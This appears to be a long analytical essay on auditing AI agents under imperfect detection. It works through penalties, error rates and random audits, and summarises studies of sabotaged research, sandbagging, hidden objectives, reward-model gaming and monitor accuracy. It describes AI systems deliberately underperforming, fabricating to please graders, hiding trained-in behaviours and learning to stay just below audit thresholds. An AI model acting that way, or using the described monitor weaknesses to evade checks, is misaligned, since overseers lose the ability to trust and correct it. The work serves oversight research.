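Two stages that read the same log are unlikely to make independent errors. If a nightly job opens every backup file, for example, the log makes all of them look in use, which can mislead both the screen and the inquiry. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the screen flags every compliant act that the inquiry would wrongly flag and misses every violation that the inquiry would miss. The share of correct findings drops from 77% to 44%, but J rises slightly because overlapping misses lose fewer violations in total. Correlated errors therefore hurt the accused more than they weaken deterrence.

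Even this case assumes that the inquiry's overall false alarm rate stays at 1%. A company that measured the rate on easy cases could badly underestimate it for the acts its screen selects, because those acts look guilty. If the inquiry confirmed 30% of the compliant acts sent to it as violations, only about 10% of its findings would be correct.

Repeated testing makes an audit more lenient when a system needs to pass only once. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) considers AI deployments that lose their certificate and retake the test. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable system, that system has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests. Halving the permitted error at each retest keeps the total chance below 5%, but soon a single failed task is enough to fail a system. A good system that fails 1% of tasks would then pass a 300-task test only 5% of the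 time. One alternative is to restore some of the permitted error after each pass. This limits the proportion of certificates that are wrong, but not the chance that at least one is wrong. deVadoss tried these schedules only on synthetic data.

### Penalties that follow the evidence

A company could also match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. On weak evidence it might require approval for the agent's deletions for a month, and on strong evidence it might withdraw the agent's permission to delete.

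Grading penalties by the strength of the evidence does not increase deterrence by itself. Deterrence depends on the gap between the expected penalty for violating and the expected penalty for complying. If penalties are capped, that gap is largest when the maximum applies to every act for which the evidence is more likely if the actor violated than if it complied. Reducing the penalty for any of these acts would lower the violator's expected penalty more than the complier's. The case for grading is that one heavy penalty may harm a wrongly accused actor more than several light ones adding up to the same amount. For example, a small supplier might survive ten modest fines but go bankrupt after a single fine equal to their total.

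Suppose the harm a penalty does to a complier grows with the square of the penalty. The least harmful way to produce a given gap between the expected penalties for violators and compliers is then to make the penalty proportional to the likelihood ratio minus one. At a ratio of r, each extra point of expected penalty for a complier adds r − 1 points to the gap, while the extra harm is proportional to the penalty already in place, so keeping the penalty proportional to r − 1 gives the most deterrence for the harm done. Evidence with a ratio of 1.5 would carry a twentieth of the penalty for evidence with a ratio of 11, and a single log entry would not take anyone from no penalty to a ruinous one. But the auditor would have to estimate the ratio itself, whereas a threshold only requires her to judge whether the ratio is above or below it.

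### When the standard is blurred

Auditors may also disagree about what a rule requires, as they could over the phrase "reason to think" in the company's deletion rule. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyses a defendant who decides how much risk to impose on others before he knows what limit a court will apply. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) returns to the same subject.

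This defendant, like Lando's driver near a faulty speed camera, may take too much care because care reduces his chance of having to pay anything. But he may also take too little, because he could escape liability and so expects to pay for only part of any extra harm.

Suppose an operator decides how many backup folders an agent may delete unchecked. The fifth folder saves 9 points of work and adds 8 points of expected harm, while the sixth saves 7 and adds 10, so five is the best number. The operator's penalty for a violation equals the full expected harm, and the operator thinks an auditor is as likely as not to object to deleting five.

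| Folders | Expected harm | Chance of a violation finding, slight blur | Expected penalty | Chance of a violation finding, heavy blur | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5% | 0.6 | 45% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 6 | 30 | 95% | 28.5 | 55% | 16.5 |

With a slight blur, going from five folders to four cuts expected penalties by 9.4 points but gives up 9 points of work, so the operator is too careful. With a heavy blur, the sixth folder adds 6.5 points of expected penalties but saves 7 points of work, so the operator is not careful enough.

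The effect of uncertainty on care depends on the penalty for a slight violation. If the penalty covers only the harm above the limit, it is almost zero for a violator who barely crosses the limit, and Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty then leads only to too little care. Dividing the penalty by the chance of punishment corrects this. If the penalty covers all the harm, the same correction is too large, and the right multiplier can be less than one. The penalty multiplier from the two-option case is therefore unreliable for an actor that can choose how careful to be.

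Later work on legal uncertainty gives firms and regulators some reason to prefer clear rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports that more uncertainty harms firms when larger deviations are more likely to draw enforcement. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that less uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions.

### Rare and severe, or frequent and mild

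Besides the threshold, a company has to choose how often to audit and how heavily to punish. Halving the audit rate and doubling the penalty changes neither the penalty gap nor a complier's average loss, so the choice depends on other factors.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study how strict an audit should be for institutions such as lenders, which score applicants and can check their claims. The applicants in their model are people who fake a feature to get accepted, but the lender's problem closely resembles that of an auditor of AI systems.

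Suppose an applicant gains 1 from being accepted, loses 0.2 by faking, and ends up 6 worse off if caught faking than if accepted. Faking is no longer worthwhile once audits catch 13% of fakes (0.8 divided by 6). Suppose also that audits flag honest applicants 22% as often as they catch fakers. Honest people then stop applying once the catch rate reaches 76%. Between 13% and 76%, extra audits deter nobody else and wrongly flag more honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy peaks at the lowest audit level that deters faking, provided accuracy is higher there than with no audits. Welfare, which also counts the harm of false accusations, peaks at the same level under a similar condition.

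This sharp peak assumes that everyone who might fake has the same costs and gains. In a simulation of 12,000 applicants who differed from one another, the firm did best at an audit intensity of about 0.80 and society at about 0.75. The firm audited slightly too much because it did not bear the harm of false accusations.

The firm and a social planner disagree more over how to combine detection and penalty. Among the combinations that are just enough to deter faking, the firm prefers the heaviest penalty the law allows and as few audits as possible, the same extreme that Becker's model of crime leads to. Each audit costs the firm money and may turn away a good applicant, but the firm loses nothing when a wrongly accused applicant suffers more. The planner counts that suffering, which in the audit model grows faster than the penalty, and so wants milder penalties and more audits.

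With values from one of the simulations, the planner's formula sets the difference between being accepted and being caught at about 4.8, and the planner detects 18% of fakes. The firm sets the difference at the maximum of 8 and detects 11%. The planner stops short of token penalties and constant audits because audits are costly and also flag honest people. When faking becomes more profitable, the planner audits more but keeps the penalty the same.

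The strict audit, with its penalty of 9,700 points, involves a trade-off similar to the firm's. It seems to harm compliers little on average, but the few it wrongly accuses may be ruined. A company that audits agents from an outside supplier has a reason to accept that trade-off, since the supplier bears most of the harm from a false alarm. If the company built the agent itself, it may lose a useful agent to a false alarm, so it has more reason to audit often and punish mildly.

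## How accurate auditors of AI have been

The worked examples so far assumed that a full inquiry flags 95% of violations and 1% of compliant acts. In tests, people auditing AI systems have been far less accurate. Automatic classifiers have come closer to those rates, but mostly on cases that their developers chose.

### Sabotaged research

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors can tell sabotaged research from honest research. AI companies plan to hand much of their safety research to AI systems, and a misaligned system could steer an experiment towards a wrong conclusion. Current models cannot run whole research projects alone, so a human expert stood in for such a system. The expert produced 22 transcripts on ten new research questions, each with the code, the logged commands, the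 results and a final report. Ten transcripts were honest attempts, and in the other 12 the expert tried to change the main conclusion.

Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, 55 of them on sabotaged transcripts. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, two ready-made audits by an AI model, other AI assistants and unlimited computing power for rerunning experiments. They also knew that about half the transcripts were sabotaged, which a real auditor would not know. The median probability of sabotage they gave was 54% for sabotaged transcripts and 40% for honest ones.

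Shenoy and colleagues summarise these answers with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged transcript gave a higher probability than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The auditors scored 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), so they may have done no better than guessing. Their probabilities had an average squared error of 0.264, slightly larger than the 0.250 an auditor would get by answering 50% every time.

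For comparison, the invented auditor in the section on strictness, whose mean scores for violations and compliant acts were 1.5 standard deviations apart, has an AUROC of 0.86. On the same normal curves, an AUROC of 0.59 corresponds to means about 0.3 standard deviations apart, and no threshold could raise net detection J above about 0.12.

The AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a company has to choose one. The table converts the results at four thresholds into J.

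| Flag at or above this probability | Audits of sabotaged transcripts flagged | Audits of honest transcripts flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55 (82%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 0.08 |
| 50% | 30 of 55 (55%) | 17 of 49 (35%) | 0.20 |
| 54% | 28 of 55 (51%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 0.20 |
| 70% | 12 of 55 (22%) | 10 of 49 (20%) | 0.01 |

(The rounded percentages in the first row would give a J of 0.09.) A threshold of 30% catches most of the sabotage, mainly because it flags nearly everything. At a threshold of 54%, J is 0.20. If a company with such auditors reviews a fifth of all acts and wants to deter a gain of 20 points, it needs a penalty of about 490 points, against 100 with perfect auditors. An honest researcher would then expect to lose 30 points to mistaken penalties, more than the 20 that sabotage would gain.

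Even a J of 0.20 is uncertain. If the audits were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.39, and the interval for J at the 30% threshold would run from −0.08 to 0.24. But the audits share ten research questions, and some auditors did as many as ten audits. Shenoy and colleagues allowed for this in their interval for the AUROC, which is nearly twice as wide as it would be if the audits were independent. If the intervals for J are widened by the same factor, both include zero. None of these intervals can account for the fact that one person produced all the sabotage.

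When violations are rare, nearly all flags would be false at these rates. Shenoy and colleagues apply the rates at the 50% threshold to 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are sabotaged. The auditors would flag about 55 sabotaged transcripts and 3,435 honest ones, so only 1.6% of their flags would be correct. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because auditors who expected so little sabotage would presumably flag fewer transcripts.

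Auditors also need to say what was wrong. The expert had planted 33 flaws across the 12 sabotaged transcripts. Auditors had 155 chances to find one of these flaws, and they fully identified the flaw 27 times, partly identified it 14 times and missed it 114 times. In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged transcripts, they found none of the flaws that mattered to the main conclusion. There were 16 flaws that no human auditor identified even partly.

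Finding a flaw doesn't prove sabotage, because honest research also contains bugs and poor choices. All three auditors of one sabotaged transcript put the probability of sabotage below 50%, including the one who had found the planted flaw. The false alarm rate in this study therefore measures how often auditors mistook ordinary research for deliberate wrongdoing. It is weak evidence of how often they would wrongly report that a file had been deleted.

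### AI models as auditors

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same transcripts to nine AI models, which could not run experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an AUROC of 0.74 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.73. Under the normal-curve assumption, either AUROC would allow a J of about 0.35. The average rate of full identification across the 33 flaws was 32% for Fable 5.1, 26% for Astra and 17% for the human auditors.

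The models probably did better than the human auditors, but this is not certain, because the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC between Astra and the humans runs from −0.11 to 0.39. Shenoy and colleagues had also refined the models' instructions on four of the ten research questions, which could have raised the models' scores. But the gap is wider without those four questions. The human auditors' score falls to 0.51, while Astra scores 0.75 and Fable 5.1 scores 0.79. The human auditors had AI help, but only from models released by June 2026, before Astra and Fable 5.1 were released.

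Several auditors together find more flaws than one does. The pooled reports of three people who each worked for 30 minutes scored 39% on the important flaws, with half credit for partial answers, compared with 25% for one person after 90 minutes. The pooled score counts every correct diagnosis and discards the wrong ones, which a company could do only if it already knew the answers. Even combined, all the human and AI reports failed to fully diagnose 13 of the 33 flaws.

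### Deliberate underperformance

An AI model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, so that its developer applies fewer safeguards. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform. A second team of three or four people had to work out which ones.

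The second team spent 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three honest ones, and the only model it considered fit to deploy was a sandbagger. Its miss rate β was one half and its false-positive rate α was 1, so J was −0.5, and penalties based on its findings would have fallen on honest models at a higher rate than on sandbaggers.

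The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one honest model, but it withdrew its correct finding against the other sandbagger. It ended with two correct classifications out of five and a J of about −0.17.

Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from so few models, and both values of J could easily be due to chance. The honest models also looked unusually suspicious, because the first team had given two of them odd but harmless habits to provoke false alarms. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked, though the auditors missed one sandbagging model.

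Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, but an auditor deciding whether to penalise the model needs to know whether it had been holding back.

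### Hidden objectives

In other tests, auditors try to discover what kind of misbehaviour somebody has trained into a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and auditors cannot retake the test once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat the test as often as needed. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as deferring to users who are wrong or secretly favouring one country's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

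The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. On the hardest group of models, success across all the tools averaged 22.2%. The miss rate therefore ranged from 42% to 78%, depending on the tools and on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models.

Accuracy varied even more with the type of misbehaviour. Using conversation alone, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The miss rates were therefore 6% and 73%, a difference that a single rate for "hidden behaviour" would conceal. An auditor with a good record on reckless deletions might miss some other violation as often as this investigator missed deference.

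Extra tools sometimes made the investigator worse. With one tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the investigator spent its time on those. An auditor who reported such confessions as findings would be raising false alarms.

None of these figures can be converted into J, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, which left no clean models on which to measure false positives. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. Someone with the list of 14 behaviours would succeed 71% of the time by picking ten at random.

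### Classifiers in use

Some developers publish error rates for classifiers that already check real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that reviews commands from the company's coding agent. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow a command. It checks commands before they run, whereas an audit takes place afterwards, but an auditor could apply the same kind of classifier to stored transcripts.

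The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company. For the real commands and cases, Youden's J is 0.83. The 17% is only about nine cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

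*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, so the gap may be smaller in real use. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false alarm rates.

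An outside test produced very different results. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, testers examined 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous situations, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The system missed 81.0% of the forbidden actions and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. The table compares the two tests and adds the share of flags that would be correct if 1% of actions were violations.

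| Test | Miss rate | False alarm rate | J | Correct flags at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real cases, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.85 | 10% |
| Anthropic's real cases, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 0.83 | 68% |
| Deliberately ambiguous cases | 81.0% | 19.8% | −0.01 | 1% |

The first two rows show a real system that runs a quick screen and then a closer check. Anthropic's second stage slightly reduces J but greatly increases the share of flags that are correct. The last row shows how much J depends on the test cases. The system detects well on one set, but on the other it blocks permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, so neither figure measures its general accuracy.

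### Why miss rates are hard to know

An auditor can check for false alarms by reviewing the acts she flagged, but nothing distinguishes her misses from the other acts she cleared. To calculate her miss rate, β, she also needs the total number of violations, which is usually what she is trying to find out.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months OpenAI used a monitor to check tens of millions of its coding agents' work sessions after the fact. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches the kinds of cases employees notice, but it does not show whether the monitor missed violations that employees also missed.

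The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported ten cases, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still have a 6% chance of catching all ten.

Anthropic's 52 real cases have a similar weakness. The company collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set omits violations too subtle for anyone to notice, so the 17% figure may well be too low.

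Researchers plant violations so that they know where the violations are. But planted violations can be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, and it is often unclear which. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the expert completed an honest version of each project before sabotaging it. This probably made the sabotage harder to catch, because a real saboteur would rarely know the true result in advance. But the expert also had to sabotage every assigned project, which probably made some of the sabotage easier to catch, because a real saboteur might have done honest work when the risk seemed too great.

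Results from the other tests may also not carry over to real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training makes their models easier to audit than models that develop bad behaviour more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues think real sandbagging could be easier to detect than the sandbagging in their test if the model writes down its plan, or harder if it adapts to the auditors. Anthropic's classifier missed fewer invented cases than real ones. On a separate set of invented attacks, stronger defences cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic.

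### Random audits

A company can estimate misses without planting anything if it audits some acts at random and records each act's probability of being chosen. Suppose an automatic screen flags 500 of the server agent's 10,000 deletions. Auditors examine all 500 and find 60 violations. They also examine a random sample of 475 (5%) of the other 9,500 and find four.

Each violation in the random sample had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so the four found there represent about 80 that the screen missed. Adding the 60 it caught brings the total to about 140, for a miss rate of 57%. Without this weighting, the company would count four misses among 64 known violations and report a miss rate of 6%. The audits also show that the screen flagged 440 of about 9,860 compliant deletions, a false alarm rate of 4.5%.

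The estimate from this method is imprecise because it rests on four cases. Chance could have produced four when the expected number was anywhere from about one to ten, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 27% to 77%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but when violations are rare, auditors have to examine many compliant acts to find a few more cases.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same weighting to decide which acts to audit in the first place. In their method, an AI system makes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score. Auditors examine every decision whose score falls below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the rest. Each error they find moves the threshold, with the aim of keeping the share of errors that escape audit at a chosen target ε. If an error had probability p of being audited,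 the threshold moves by

η(1 − p − ε)/p

where η sets the size of the steps. Suppose ε is 10%, γ is 5% and η is 0.01. An error found in a random check raises the threshold by 0.17, so auditors examine more decisions. An error found below the threshold, where p is 1, lowers it by 0.001. The movements balance when auditors find 170 errors below the threshold for each one they find at random above it. That one stands for 20 errors, of which 19 escape audit, and 19 out of 190 is 10%.

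Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected number of errors that escape audit, divided by the expected number of all errors, differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ)/n

where n is the expected number of errors. The confidence scores can be worthless, and the AI system can even change its behaviour in response to earlier audits. Poor scores only mean more audits. In trials on screening harmful requests and labelling data, the methods kept to their targets and needed fewer human reviews than the alternatives.

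The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With the values above, the limit on the deviation is 120 divided by n, the number of errors. After 140 errors the limit is 86 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. A limit of 5 points requires 2,400 errors, and at a 1% base rate the system would have to make 240,000 decisions to produce that many. Gibbs and colleagues offer a different error measure for such cases.

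They also assume that auditors judge every decision they examine correctly. The guarantee covers only the share of errors that nobody examines, not the errors that an auditor examines but fails to recognise. If 10% of violations escape audit, an auditor who recognises only half of all violations would find at most 45% of them, assuming that the violations that escape are no easier or harder to recognise than the rest.

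False alarms also distort random audits. If the full inquiry wrongly flags 1% of compliant acts, the random sample of 475 deletions yields about five false findings on top of the four real ones. After weighting, the five false findings add more than 90 violations that never happened to the estimate of 80.

A company that knows its auditors' error rates can correct for this, much as epidemiologists correct for an imperfect medical test. If π is the base rate, auditors who examine a random sample will flag a share q = α + πJ, so:

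π = (q − α)/J

When J is small, the correction magnifies any uncertainty in its inputs. For the human auditors of research transcripts, α was about 0.31 and J about 0.20. If they flagged 32% of a random sample, the estimated base rate of sabotage would be 5%, and if they flagged 33%, it would be 10%. The estimate of α comes from 49 audits and could be wrong by more than ten percentage points, so auditors this inaccurate cannot tell a company whether sabotage is common or absent.

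## How AI systems and auditors respond to one another

The accuracy tests described above measured auditors against a fixed set of cases. Once findings carry penalties, the cases change, because AI systems do less of what auditors punish and may do more of what they overlook. Auditors who rarely find anything may also stop looking. An auditor's miss rate after a year of enforcement can therefore differ a lot from the rate measured beforehand.

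### What a penalty can do to a model

Most companies run a model with fixed *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Fining the server agent for deleting the backups doesn't change its weights, so it is just as likely to delete files afterwards. The operator can withdraw its permission to delete files, which prevents violations but doesn't make the agent less inclined to commit them.

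Penalties can change a model's inclinations through training. The developer turns audit findings into *rewards*, which are scores for the model's attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's economics of crime to this process. In the paper's usage, a model has an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes it more likely to do it, whether or not the model thinks about rewards.

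A fine for each finding against an agent can also give its developer a reason to retrain it, though users will see no change until the next version arrives. But the developer may find it cheaper to make violations harder to detect.

A model might also work out the consequences for itself. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model was taking a biology test and had read in the documentation that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers, then guessed that the real test was whether it would do so, and submitted correct ones. This is a single transcript, but it suggests that a model can respond to a penalty it has only read about.

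### Training on noisy findings

Suppose the server agent meets a full disk many times during training and, with probability v each time, deletes files it should keep. It gains g points for each violation because deleting those files clears the disk faster. Auditors examine a share a of the agent's acts, and the agent loses F points whenever they find a violation. On average, a violation then scores g − aFJ points more than a compliant act, where J is the auditors' true positive rate minus their false positive rate and aFJ is the difference in expected penalty between the two acts.

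In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a single adjustable number sets the agent's odds of violating. The average training step changes that number in proportion to:

v(1 − v)(g − aFJ)

If the last bracket is negative, the agent violates less often after the step. Net detection J multiplies the whole penalty, so when J is 0.5, penalties push the agent towards compliance half as hard as they would if the findings were perfect. When J is zero, they don't push it at all. When J is negative, they push it towards violating, and a larger F makes it learn to violate faster.

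Agarwal and colleagues derive the same condition with one more factor. They assume that, with probability ε, the model attempts to comply but commits a violation, or the reverse. This multiplies the penalty gap by 1 − 2ε, so if one attempt in ten goes wrong, the gap shrinks by a fifth.

The training signal also scales with v(1 − v), where v is the agent's violation rate. This factor is 0.25 when the agent violates half the time and about 0.01 when it violates 1% of the time, so the signal is about 25 times weaker when violations are that rare. Training on audit findings may therefore remove common violations quickly but leave a few for a long time.

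A developer, like a company, can make up for a low J with larger penalties, but in training, larger penalties also magnify the random errors in what the agent learns.

An experiment with AI graders fits this account fairly well. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (one to two billion parameters) to earn high scores from *reward models*, which score every answer. One reward model came from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and neither could check facts. The researchers then asked the trained models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that did not exist.

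Before training, the Qwen grader scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than admissions of uncertainty, so it was in effect an auditor with a negative J for fabrication. Training models against it raised the share of fabricated answers from 83% to 97% in one model family and from 95% to 100% in the other.

Both graders were nearly blind to another fault, which was agreeing with a user who suggests a wrong answer. They scored such answers about the same as others, which corresponds to a J near zero, and training hardly changed how often the models gave them. (Nobody measured miss and false alarm rates for these graders, so the sign of J is an inference from the scores.)

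The Llama grader gave higher scores to responses that appeared diligent, such as explanations of how to look something up. Models trained against it fabricated in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training. This is similar to an operator switching off the server agent to avoid false alarms.

### Frequent and mild, or rare and severe

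In theory, frequent mild audits deter no better than rare severe ones with the same penalty gap, but they do less harm to actors who are wrongly accused. Wang and colleagues found another reason to prefer frequent mild audits, based on how models learn.

In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen model against a Qwen grader and audited a random share of its answers. An audit replaced the grader's score with the average score from two stronger reward models. If the grader had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance, the model also received a penalty proportional to the excess. The audit rate multiplied by the penalty per point of excess was always 1. Two other AI models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than those it gave before this training.

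| Audit rate | Fine per point of excess | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Reference score for every answer | none | 75.7% |

Across the three audited conditions, a tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the share of comparisons won by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came between 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% added only half a point, so the results are of little help in deciding how far a company should raise its audit rate.

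Rare fines seem to work poorly in training because they fall on so few answers. Each training step used 512 answers. At an audit rate of 2%, auditors examined about ten of them, and at the start of training only about one of those ten would have exceeded the tolerance. The huge fine on that one answer then dominated the step. At 20%, about ten answers per step received a fine a tenth as large. Some training methods rescale rewards by their spread. Wang and colleagues did not, and doing so might have reduced the effect of the large fines.

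Frequent audits also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from. To separate this effect from that of the fines, Wang and colleagues ran audits at a 5% rate without fines. The model won 68.0% of comparisons, so at that rate the fines account for most of the gain. They did not run this test at 20%, where the extra information could matter more.

The larger limitation is that the experiment treats the reference score as the truth, so its audits have no misses or false alarms by construction. The AI judges agreed with the reference score on about 86% of calibration pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether frequent audits still work better when the auditor is often wrong. With frequent audits, each false alarm would have a smaller effect, which should help, but the average effect of false alarms on what the model learns would be the same.

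Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which examined any answer that the Qwen grader scored much higher than the Llama grader did. The model trained with these audits won 73.1% of comparisons, the best result for partial audits, but targeted audits improved the model no more per audit than random ones. The number of targeted audits was also harder to predict, because the two graders disagreed more as the model changed. The threshold for the score gap would have selected 5% of answers before training, but the audits ended up covering 8.2%.

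A model can also learn to stay just below a fixed audit threshold. Tax researchers look for this behaviour by counting people whose reported income falls just under a limit, and Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the training answers. They found 3.7% more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the model had learned to avoid audits. Random audits deter only if the model cannot predict them, and Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gans and Holden on when random oversight deters AI agents capable of concealment.

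### When compliance stops the auditor looking

In the calculations so far, the company chooses the audit rate. But an auditor carries out the audits, and she has her own reasons for examining an act or leaving it alone.

Agarwal and colleagues model this as a game between a *solver*, which can comply or violate, and an auditor, who can audit or not. Suppose the server agent gains 20 points from a violation and loses 100 if the auditor finds it. The auditor gains 50 points for each violation she catches and loses 2 for each audit. Suppose for now that she makes no errors. If fewer than 4% of deletions are violations, she loses more points than she gains from an audit on average, so she stops auditing. The agent then gains by violating, and violations increase until auditing is worthwhile again.

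The two sides balance only when neither can gain by changing its behaviour:

share of acts that comply = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + loss from auditing a compliant act)

audit rate = gain from violating / penalty

If the auditor's only loss from examining a compliant act is the cost of the audit, 96% of deletions comply and she audits 20% of all deletions.

The penalty does not appear in the first formula. If the company doubles it to 200 points, the auditor can deter the agent with half as many audits, so the audit rate falls to 10% and violations stay at 4%. Agarwal and colleagues cite George Tsebelis's 1990 article on this kind of game, *Penalty has no impact on crime*. To reduce violations, the company has to change what the auditor gains or spends. If it halves the cost of an audit, violations fall to 2%.

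Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning agents will not generally settle at this balance, so violations and audits may rise and fall in turn.

Errors change the auditor's incentives too. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%, she has to audit about 31% of acts, instead of 20%, to cancel the agent's gain. But if the company gives her 50 points for every finding, right or wrong, false alarms bring her an average of 2.5 points per audit of a compliant act, which is more than the 2 points she loses by auditing. She will then audit everything, even if the agent never violates. Violations disappear, but every compliant deletion loses an average of 5 points to false findings.

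#### An auditor that stopped auditing

Agarwal and colleagues tested these ideas on a small coding system. The solver, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, either wrote a program or declined the problem. The auditor, another language model, could write a test that it expected the program to fail, or write no test. Hidden tests showed whether the program was correct, and both models learned from the outcome.

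In one run the rewards stayed at their default values. Partway through, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had become more competent, so the auditor had too little reason to keep checking.

Good behaviour by the solver may not fully explain why the auditor stopped auditing. On problems held back from training, about 60% of the solver's outputs were still wrong at the end of the run, only slightly below the 62% at the start. The auditor therefore had plenty of errors to catch, though the solver may have done better on the training problems. Writing a test that exposes a bug is difficult, and the default rewards may have made it safer for the auditor to stay silent. The run is good evidence that an auditor can stop auditing during training, but weaker evidence that the solver's good behaviour was the cause.

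In another run, a controller kept switching among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently given good results. Wrong answers fell to 29%, while they stayed around 60% in the runs with fixed rewards. Much of the drop came from the solver declining more problems. On a separate set of 400 coding problems, this solver answered 57% wrongly, against 84% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer. Agarwal and colleagues ran each version only once, so another run could give different results.

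#### Fixing the audit rate in advance

A company can set the audit rate itself, so that audits continue even if the auditor loses interest. If it commits to auditing slightly more than 20% of deletions, chosen at random, even when the auditors find nothing, the violation in the first example is never worthwhile. The company has to keep paying for audits that look useless, which may be hard to justify when it sets its budget.

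Adjusting audit rates to what people report may not help. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study people who can overstate their claims to a benefit, and an agency that announces its audit policy in advance. Under their assumptions, an agency that can change its audit rates after seeing the overall pattern of claims does no better than one with fixed rates. They also assume that audits never err, so the result may not hold for an auditor who often makes mistakes.

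Agarwal and colleagues propose a version for AI auditors. An auditor that takes little compute reads every answer and passes the ones it flags to a more reliable judge, who also receives a random share of the rest. When the judge finds a violation that the auditor let through, both the solver and the auditor lose reward, so the auditor can no longer ignore violations without risk. The random checks deter violations only if the penalty is large enough and violations end in a negative verdict more often than compliant acts do.

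### Violations the auditor cannot recognise

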